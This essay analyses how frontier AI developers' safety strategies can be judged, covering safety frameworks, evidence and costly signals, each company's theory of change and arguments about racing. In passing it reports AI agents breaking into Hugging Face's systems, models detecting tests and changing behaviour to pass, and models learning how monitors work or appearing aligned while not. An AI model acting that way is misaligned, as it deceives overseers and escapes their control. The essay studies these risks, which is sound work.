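# Judging the safety strategies of frontier AI developers: theories of change and the evidence for them

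## What a safety strategy is and what counts as evidence about it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the time. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each has published an account of how it intends to keep its most capable models from causing severe harm, and some also claim that their work will make the arrival of advanced AI safer for everyone. A safety strategy is such an account together with the conduct it calls for. Judging one from outside is hard because the harms lie mostly in the future, the companies hold most of the information, and nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular company.

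### The documents

The basic document is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. According to a late-2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review of the science for governments, the policies deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour by AI models, and many of their measures are voluntary.

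Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development as well. In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model qualified because, with the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

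A developer publishes a system card with a new model to report the model's tests and safeguards. System cards can contain little detail, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes. A risk report is broader. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model, and includes some models that only its own staff use. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out its case on misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) as a series of numbered claims, so a critic can challenge each one separately. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Aviation and nuclear engineers call a full argument of this kind a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards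 safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as a goal that the company is still working towards.

### Three questions that people run together

The documents rest on a theory of change, the chain of causes by which a company says its actions will lead to a safer outcome. Suppose a town council wants fewer children hurt in traffic, so it hires a crossing warden for the road outside the school. Its theory of change is that the warden will stop the cars, the children will cross safely, and fewer of them will end up in hospital. This can fail in three ways. Most of the accidents may happen at a bus stop two streets away, the warden may often fail to turn up, or parents may already have been running a volunteer rota, which they disbanded when the council stepped in.

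The same three doubts apply to an AI developer: whether its plan would be adequate if carried out (adequacy), whether the company is carrying it out (follow-through), and whether the world is safer because the company takes part (net effect). Much of the argument about AI companies goes wrong because one side offers evidence on follow-through and the other replies about net effect.

A company can follow through well on an inadequate plan. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic specifies that this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could pass every year with a plan that would not prevent a catastrophe. The policy also lists the measures Anthropic plans to take itself alongside those the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk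 reliably low. At the higher thresholds, the industry list is more demanding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz infers in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, by Anthropic's own account, anything less than the industry list is presumably not enough.

Some failures to follow a safety policy matter much more than others. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had omitted some standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability from others. It judged the added risk minimal, which seems right, at least about the delay. A later lapse looks more serious. According to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in the classifiers (automated filters) that guard against misuse for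 chemical and biological weapons.

Adequacy is the question with the least settled standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that aviation and nuclear regulators use explicit numerical limits on risk, while AI safety frameworks typically do not. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that outsiders should not expect such rigour yet. He compared early frameworks to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company tries out and improves, and suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. Karnofsky later led the writing of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so he has a stake in that view. His approach is reasonable while the dangers are small, but it is less reassuring if a model becomes dangerous before companies have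 improved their frameworks enough.

A strategy's net effect can differ from both its adequacy and the developer's adherence to it. A developer might fully follow an adequate plan and still leave the world worse off, if its presence drove careless rivals to move faster. Conversely, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to install safeguards while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. By that reasoning, a company could break a promise to pause and leave the world safer. Many people reject the premise. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center for AI Safety's own newsletter, reports that the centre led a statement on Anthropic's risk-taking the day before the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. The statement has drawn more than 1,000 signatories.

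### When an observation is evidence

An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely if the claim is true than if the claim is false. This is easy to forget because people tend to ask only whether an event fits their view, when it may fit the rival view just as well.

Take a company that delays the release of a model, and two hypotheses about it. On one, safety governs its decisions when safety and revenue conflict. On the other, commerce does. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a delay has probability 0.6 if safety governs and 0.3 if commerce does. The rule for updating is:

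odds after = odds before × (probability if safety governs ÷ probability if commerce governs)

The ratio here is 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2. Someone who began with even odds should now hold odds of 2 to 1 in favour of safety, a probability of 67%. A more sceptical reader who began at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to 2 to 4, or 33%. Both readers give the delay the same weight as evidence, but they still disagree about the company because they began with different odds.

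If engineering problems delay most large models, whatever the company's motives, so that both probabilities are 0.6, the ratio is 1 and a delay is not evidence either way. With the original numbers, an on-time release is also evidence. It has probability 0.4 if safety governs and 0.7 if commerce does, so even odds that safety governs fall to 4 to 7, or about 36%. If there is a delay instead, the odds rise to 2 to 1, and a second delay would double them to 4 to 1, but only if it happened independently of the first. Two delays caused by the same chip shortage are little more evidence than one.

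Most of the disagreement is about the lower number, the chance that a purely commercial company would have done the same thing. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Four months earlier, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that, with customers and regulators watching, a developer that cared only about revenue would also have had reason to hesitate. So the delay probably favours the safety hypothesis, but by less than it would have without the incident.

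Likewise, passing a safety test is evidence that a model is safe to the degree that an unsafe model would have failed. NPR reported that evaluators worry about models that detect they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. The better models get at this, the more often an unsafe one passes, and the weaker the evidence from a pass.

### Costly signals

Some actions separate the hypotheses better than others, and the usual reason is cost. A costly signal is an action that is informative because a company without the stated motive would be unlikely to pay for it. In terms of the example, the expense pushes down the 0.3. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines the idea slightly differently in a 2023 brief, as a statement or action for which the sender pays a price on backing down. It describes four mechanisms:

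- Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs fall due at the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later and keep recurring, as with continued verification.
- Reducible costs also fall due at the start, but the sender can earn them back over time.

The pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if adequate safeguards are not in place, is a clear case of tying hands. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained one, but Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Williams and Freund observe that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously. They also note that a footnote would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. This made the commitment less binding, and so weaker evidence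 than many readers took it to be.

OpenAI's new monitoring looks more like an installment cost. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put its computing overhead at about 20%. That is a lot of money at OpenAI's scale, but a company with purely commercial motives might also pay it to avoid another breach. If safety-motivated and purely commercial companies would both accept an expense, it gives outsiders little evidence of which kind of company they are looking at, however large it is. The other worry is that a signal may be easy to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal stands for.

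An exchange in October 2026 shows how these points get mixed together. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, had listed actions by Anthropic that he thought fit poorly with its stated mission, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied with a list of safety measures that had cost the company business. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes the full reply. One measure was delaying the Mythos class of models, which Anthropic had in February and kept from general release until June. Amodei also defended much of what Calvin criticised, saying it followed from Anthropic's theory of change. He calls this theory a "race to the top" and says it works better if the company is at the frontier.

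Comparing the lengths of the two lists settles nothing. Anthropic's strategy openly requires it to stay at the frontier, so huge computing deals are about as likely if the company is following its plan as if it has abandoned it, which makes them almost no evidence of follow-through. They do matter a great deal to Anthropic's net effect, because they speed up the whole industry. The Mythos delay is better evidence of motive, since Amodei says Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by delaying. Zvi accepts that the measures on Amodei's list involved sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of which the public can't see, forced Anthropic to act.

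### The counterfactual problem

A company's net effect depends on what would have happened had it acted differently or not existed, which nobody can observe. The spread of safety frameworks is one small example. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's, which suggests that Anthropic deserves credit for them. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve companies published frameworks following the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, so government pressure may also explain the spread. How much credit Anthropic deserves depends on whether the other companies would have published frameworks without its example, and on how similar those would have been to the ones they wrote.

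The answer also depends on the comparison. Someone could consistently believe that the world would be safer if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, but not if Anthropic paused tomorrow. Founding the company may have sped up competition that might continue without it if it stopped now.

Developers also use counterfactuals to defend their own decisions. Anthropic's policy allows what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its systems pose relatively less risk when the risks from other companies' systems are taken into account. This can be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, each can find its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to approve any risk report in which the argument plays a major role.

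### What outsiders get to see

Almost all of this evidence reaches the public through the companies. In Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes of its progress, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith," but outsiders mostly have little else to go on. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded that, by the company's own assessment, it had met a goal it had set for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, ahead of schedule. Stelling and colleagues, who assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, also found many commitments too vague for a reader to determine whether a company had kept them.

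If a company would publish a good safety result whatever its motives and withhold a bad one, then a good result is weak evidence and silence is hard to interpret. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety results, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. During those weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested the model thoroughly or not at all. An admission against a company's interest, such as Anthropic's admission of an eleven-month gap in its filters, deserves more trust than a favorable claim. But comparing companies by their known failures can be misleading, because the developer that discloses the most will have the longest list.

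External reviewers, people or bodies outside the company that examine its models, data or safety arguments, can correct for some of this. How much they can correct depends on the terms of their access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's three tiers of access. Reviewers in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is in the highest tier, where Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto findings. A lack of published criticism from METR is therefore more informative than a lack of it from a reviewer in the lowest tier. METR used this freedom in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that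 they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

No single kind of evidence covers all three questions well:

| Kind of evidence | Adequacy | Follow-through | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal models of competition | Little | No | Yes, if the assumptions hold |
| Grades for published plans | Yes | Little | No |
| Promises compared with conduct | No | Yes | Little |
| Release and pause decisions | Little | Yes | Partly |
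| Revenue, investors and control | No | Partly, through incentives | Partly |
| Safety tests and incidents | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Outside reviewers and staff | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Effects on rivals and on law | No | Little | Yes |

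## The strategies the developers state

A theory of change, like the case in a risk report, is easier to test as a list of separate claims. No frontier developer publishes its strategy in that form, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written enough for a reader to assemble such a list. A strategy can be unlikely to work even if every claim it depends on is plausible. For example, if it depends on six claims and each independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. This calculation is a simplification, because real claims are rarely independent and a strategy may do some good even if one of its claims is false.

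### Anthropic

Anthropic explained its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which it published six months before its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The company did not claim to know how hard alignment would be, meaning the task of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It described three kinds of scenario:

- In optimistic scenarios, existing training techniques are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption.
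- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic expects to make the most difference in intermediate scenarios, by finding and spreading safe ways to train powerful models. In a pessimistic scenario, it promises to collect evidence that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe and to "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions can stop anyone from building dangerous AI. In a scenario nearly that bad, it might try to halt AI progress while safety research catches up.

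This plan requires Anthropic to have very capable models of its own. The company thinks that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety techniques don't work on small models. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. Anthropic also argues that if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to retrain a model and examine its internal workings.

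Anthropic saw from the start that this could backfire by speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The company now has a reason to want a lead. Its "race to the top" argument is that a safety-minded company at the frontier prompts rivals and lawmakers to raise their standards.

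Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this should work. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, responsible practices attract talented staff that rivals also want, and detailed risk analyses help the public to oversee the industry. His most concrete example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also rejects the common reading of the phrase as hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

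| | Anthropic's claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several developers can build very capable AI, so it will probably arrive with or without Anthropic. | Progress stalls, or rivals slow down when Anthropic does. |
| 2 | Safety research needs frontier models in the hands of a safety-minded company. | Researchers without such models produce most of the useful results. |
| 3 | Anthropic can stay near the frontier and keep its priorities. | It repeatedly drops safeguards it had called necessary when they become expensive. |
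| 4 | Its example improves rivals' safety by more than its presence increases their speed. | Rivals copy only the cheap practices, while competition with Anthropic shortens their schedules. |
| 5 | Its research can show which scenario the world is in. | Models that passed the hardest tests turn out to have been misaligned. |
| 6 | If the evidence is pessimistic, Anthropic will sound the alarm and stop. | Strong warning signs appear, and the company raises the bar for what counts as one. |

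Anthropic expects it to be hard to know which scenario the world is in. *Core views* warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. If a model behaves well on very demanding tests, alignment may be easy, or the model may have learned to appear aligned. Anthropic thought it would be nearly impossible to tell these apart with most methods and "merely very difficult" with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Advances in interpretability would therefore support this strategy more than more good test results would.

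Anthropic wrote that it should always act on the assumption that it may be in a pessimistic scenario, unless it has sufficient evidence that it is not. A critic treats this as a commitment in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is difficult to hold Anthropic to it, because the company didn't specify what evidence would be sufficient or what acting on the assumption would rule out. A company could train a larger model with extra precautions and say it had complied.

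In his notes on *Core views*, Matuschak also objected that Anthropic had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom he expected to face strong pressure to accelerate. Nor had it explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. The race to the top is an answer to the second complaint, although Amodei's evidence for the recruitment effect is his own experience. The strategy makes the first complaint more pressing, since a company that has to stay near the front needs a great deal of money.

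It is less clear how close to the front Anthropic needs to be. In his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, which Zvi reproduces, Amodei said that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. Calvin had complained about an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that episode better. By November he was more guarded, writing in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. He also acknowledged that being ahead accelerates the field. The case for leading therefore depends on whether the influence Anthropic would lose by dropping back outweighs the time everyone else would gain, and Amodei has not published an estimate of either.

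The strategy also changed in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies also had to slow the growth of capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The first step of his plan is embedded evaluators, external reviewers who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. The next is for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and the last is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic can carry out only the first step alone. Some of the coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support, and Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown.

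### OpenAI

OpenAI's central idea is iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models so that society and the developer learn from each before the next. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company says it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, as a sudden break. That view called for treating current systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, which OpenAI says is why it initially held back GPT-2 in 2019. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

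Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reports his view that the document biases OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would be a serious flaw, because a developer can release models gradually and still require itself to show that each step is safe before taking it.

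The Preparedness Framework is supposed to provide that check. Constantin reported that OpenAI has been rewriting it since the Hugging Face breach. When a model is too risky for general release, OpenAI can limit it to trusted users or a restricted setting, or keep it private and release tools it has developed. Some evidence suggests that the learning works as intended. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. Its staff turned the failures they had seen into tests and found that a model that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in real use.

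OpenAI also relies on defence in depth, which means stacking safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four safeguards misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets through. If there is also a 1% chance that something defeats all four at once, such as the model having learned how its monitors work, the rate rises to about one in 100. A fifth safeguard with the same weakness would barely lower that rate, so whether the safeguards share a weakness matters more than how many there are.

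OpenAI's most ambitious idea is to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. In 2023 it announced that it wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on large amounts of computing power. Since then, it has shown that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws in a model's work, and that a model's reasoning can help improve its own alignment. OpenAI believes the approach will extend to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but concedes that "it's not yet proven". In September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, unless it can be done safely.

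| | OpenAI's claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capabilities grow gradually, so the lessons from one model apply to the next. | A new model has a dangerous ability or failure that tests of earlier models gave no hint of. |
| 2 | Real use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss, at an acceptable cost. | A release causes severe harm that OpenAI can't reverse. |
| 3 | The Preparedness Framework identifies models that need stronger safeguards. | A model rated below a threshold causes the harm that the threshold was meant to anticipate. |
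| 4 | Layers of safeguards rarely fail together. | One weakness lets an incident through several layers. |
| 5 | AI systems can help to align more capable successors. | Automated research improves capabilities much faster than alignment, or produces convincing alignment results that are wrong. |
| 6 | OpenAI will hold a model back when safeguards fall short. | It releases a model on schedule after the model fails an important test. |

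Using AI to align AI is partly circular. Before people trust an automated researcher's safety results, they need to know that the researcher is trustworthy or be able to check its work. Checking a mathematical proof that a computer can verify is easy, but checking a claim that a training method will still work on a more capable model is much harder, because nobody has that model yet. So automation may help most with the parts of alignment that have clear answers, leaving the rest to people.

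OpenAI's own recent statements give some reason to doubt that lessons from one level of capability carry over to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI said that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If each level brings surprises, experience with the previous one is a weaker guide. The Hugging Face breach exposed a different gap in iterative deployment, because the agents involved had not been released. Learning from models in use does little about harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. In response, OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release.

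### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind gives the most systematic account of its technical approach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers into four groups. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses AI to cause. Misalignment is harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intentions. Mistakes are harms that the system causes unknowingly. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, companies and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

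To prevent misuse, the paper proposes finding dangerous capabilities early, then using security and access restrictions to keep them from people who would do harm. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a well-behaved model, partly through amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In case that training fails, developers also monitor the model and restrict its access, as they would with an employee who might be a spy. The paper presents this as a research agenda with many unsolved problems.

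| | Google DeepMind's claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current methods will continue to produce the most capable systems for some time. | A different method takes over, and existing safety techniques don't transfer to it. |
| 2 | Abilities won't jump sharply when computing power and research effort increase a little. | A modest increase produces a large jump in general ability. |
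| 3 | Developers can find dangerous capabilities and restrict them before others exploit them. | Outsiders draw a dangerous ability out of a released model after its tests found none. |
| 4 | With AI help, people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. | Supervisors with AI help approve more bad work as models improve. |
| 5 | Monitoring and restricted access can contain a misaligned model. | Models in realistic trials often get past their monitors. |

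Shah and colleagues assume gradual progress in a narrower sense than OpenAI does. They assume that abilities rise gradually relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, not necessarily over time. If AI systems begin to supply most of the research effort, that input could multiply within months. Progress would then still be gradual relative to the inputs, but it would feel abrupt to the people trying to test each new model.

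Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework turns part of this into policy. Its capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, cover misuse and the possibility that a model undermines human control. In the February 2025 version, Google described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The strategy does not include a way to get them to do so. Shah and colleagues mostly leave aside structural risks such as competition between developers. Their plan could be technically adequate and still fail because competition left nobody time to carry it out.

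### Developers that state less

Meta's best-known safety argument was for openness. In a 2024 essay, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that publishing model weights, the numbers that define a trained model, makes AI safer because more people can examine it and no single company controls it. A year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it published. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) dealt with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but didn't explain how to align systems more capable than people. Open release also fits poorly with learning by deployment, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

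xAI's founder, Elon Musk, suggested in 2023 that an AI that sought above all to understand the universe would preserve humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. This is a theory of change of a sort, but its central step is a guess about how curiosity would affect a powerful mind's other aims. xAI's 2025 risk management framework was far more practical, with numerical limits such as how often a model may answer dangerous questions. When Amodei called for slower progress, Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he outlined no specific policy.

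Mistral, the leading French developer, signed the voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit and later the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In public, it justifies its work mostly by appealing to open models and European independence. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments through an industry alliance on matters such as safety teams and testing. Such commitments describe procedures, and a company can keep all of them without having a view on how to control a system more capable than its staff. Outsiders therefore have less to test than they do with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though that doesn't show that Mistral and the Chinese companies do less safety work.

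### Shared assumptions and differences

The three detailed strategies all assume that researchers can solve alignment while capabilities advance. Amodei qualifies this assumption the most. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He writes that researchers can learn a great deal about these problems from current models, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He still thinks alignment research needs advancing models, but he no longer thinks it will keep up however fast competition pushes capabilities forward.

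All three also assume that warning signs will appear in time. The Hugging Face incident is encouraging in one respect, because several companies changed their plans after agents behaved alarmingly but hurt nobody. But Amodei worries that within six to twelve months of that September, a group of agents with similar motives and greater abilities could take over large parts of the internet. If he is right, a warning may come less than a year before a disaster. Seeing the signs also depends on how openly models reason. OpenAI points out that a monitor can more easily catch a model that writes down its intention to cheat than one that doesn't.

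The last shared assumption is that the company will act on what it sees. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why the company would figure this out, or why it would then stop. The promise is vague, since it doesn't name a finding that would trigger it or a person outside the company who could declare it triggered. The caution that followed the Hugging Face breach is only a weak test of the promise, because a company gives up far less by pausing temporarily than by stopping for good.

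The strategies differ most in what they depend on outside the company. OpenAI's depends on large numbers of people using its models, because much of the learning comes from that use. Anthropic's depends on rivals paying attention to its safety practices. Google DeepMind's technical plan depends on neither, and in principle any developer could follow it. The same event can therefore hurt one strategy more than another. If rivals ignored every safety practice Anthropic introduced, Anthropic would lose its main justification for being at the frontier, but OpenAI could still learn from its own releases. A sudden jump in AI ability would do the most damage to the strategies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both explicitly assume gradual progress.

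The developers' positions have converged somewhat since September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei on the need to slow down and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Romero. Agreement among competitors is useful if the obstacle is coordination, but it is weak evidence that their shared assumptions are true, since all of them have reasons to prefer a plan that lets them continue.

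### If alignment is very hard

Many critics think these plans share a flaw that better execution can't fix. Suppose methods that work on systems weaker than people stop working on systems much stronger than people. At some point, AI would become able to overpower humanity. Before then, developers can learn from their mistakes, but afterwards a serious mistake may be permanent. The methods would have to work the first time, and nobody could fully test them under those conditions beforehand, because a system with no chance of taking control doesn't face the same choice as one that could succeed.

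On this view, learning step by step provides less protection than it seems to. Tests and interpretability may reveal that a model is deceptive without showing anyone how to train one that isn't. A developer with rivals close behind is also tempted to train a worrying behaviour away in a few weeks rather than spend a year looking for its cause, which may remove the warning sign without fixing the problem. A more careful company would handle many steps better, but it would still be building a system it didn't know how to control, on a schedule set partly by its rivals.

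The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, it argues that if there is a decent chance superintelligence would cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid that. OpenAI cites the same uncertainty as a reason to proceed and learn. Zvi applies the objection to Anthropic, arguing that if even the best safety standard among developers is still far too low, the company draws its rivals into a race for capability in exchange for safety practices that won't be enough. Some politicians also think slowing down is insufficient. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful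 for people to control.

The companies reply that nobody has shown alignment to be that hard. Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends heavily on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. The companies also argue that research on weak models can't settle how hard alignment is, so a long wait might produce less knowledge than its supporters expect. Amodei also argues that stopping is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

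In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei is harsher about some of the pessimists, who in his view called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that this comes close to attacking a straw man. Amodei's criticism also does not answer the argument about having to succeed the first time, which doesn't depend on the pessimists' tone.

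Anthropic and MIRI are closer than they appear on what should happen if alignment is essentially unsolvable, since Anthropic has itself written that nobody should develop very advanced AI in that case. They disagree about who has to prove what while the answer is unknown. MIRI wants developers to show that they can build superintelligence safely before they try. Anthropic took a similar position in 2023, when it wrote that it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Amodei's 2026 statement is closer to the opposite default, since he believes that safe development is possible and would stop if he came to think it wasn't. The 2023 default seems better, because a pessimistic scenario could easily look like an optimistic one.

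The argument about authoritarian states carries weight against the demand that one company or country stop alone, but much less against a pause that everyone joins. Zvi would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. If he would, his dispute with the advocates of a ban is largely about whether such a pause is feasible, and progress in diplomacy and in verifying agreements should change his mind. If he would not, his position depends on how hard he thinks alignment is and how much he values getting the benefits of AI sooner.

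## Arguments and models of competition between developers

Until such a pause exists, a company that worries about advanced AI must either compete to build it or stay out. Theory alone cannot settle that choice, but formal models of races help identify the facts it depends on. They also give reasons to doubt some common assumptions, such as the idea that adding a careful competitor always makes a race safer.

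### Arguments for and against taking part

People who favour taking part make three main arguments:

- Other companies will build very capable AI anyway, and both they and lawmakers pay more attention to a company at the frontier than to one outside it. A careful company would use that attention to raise standards. Taking part therefore makes the whole industry safer.
- Some important safety research requires frontier models, and less careful companies would do too little of it. A careful company therefore needs frontier models of its own.
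- The company that leads when AI becomes dangerous will largely determine how much care goes into it. A careful company has a real chance of being that leader, and would take more precautions than the rival it displaced. Taking part therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe.

Opponents reply with arguments of their own:

- A new competitor shortens everyone's schedules, but safety research and legislation don't speed up to match. Taking part therefore leaves less time for this work before AI becomes dangerous.
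- A successful newcomer encourages others to enter, and its employees may leave to found competitors, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Each extra company gives the rest another reason to hurry. Taking part therefore speeds up the race by more than the newcomer's own work.
- A company with a reputation for care attracts investors and researchers who would have avoided a reckless one. Much of their money and work goes into making models more capable. Taking part therefore speeds up the technology that worries them.
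- When respected safety researchers build frontier AI, the public and lawmakers may conclude that building it is acceptable. That relieves the pressure on every developer, including the careless ones. Taking part therefore weakens outside restraints on the industry.

These arguments can all be partly right. The favourable ones mostly depend on the company being more careful than its rivals, while most of the objections apply however careful it is. A good reputation even strengthens the objections about talent and legitimacy, because a company that nobody trusted would attract fewer idealistic researchers and do less to make the industry respectable.

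Developers can be too quick to accept the premise that others will build the technology anyway, because competitors often overestimate each other. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*). Even if others would eventually build the technology, a new developer may bring it forward by years.

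### A break-even calculation

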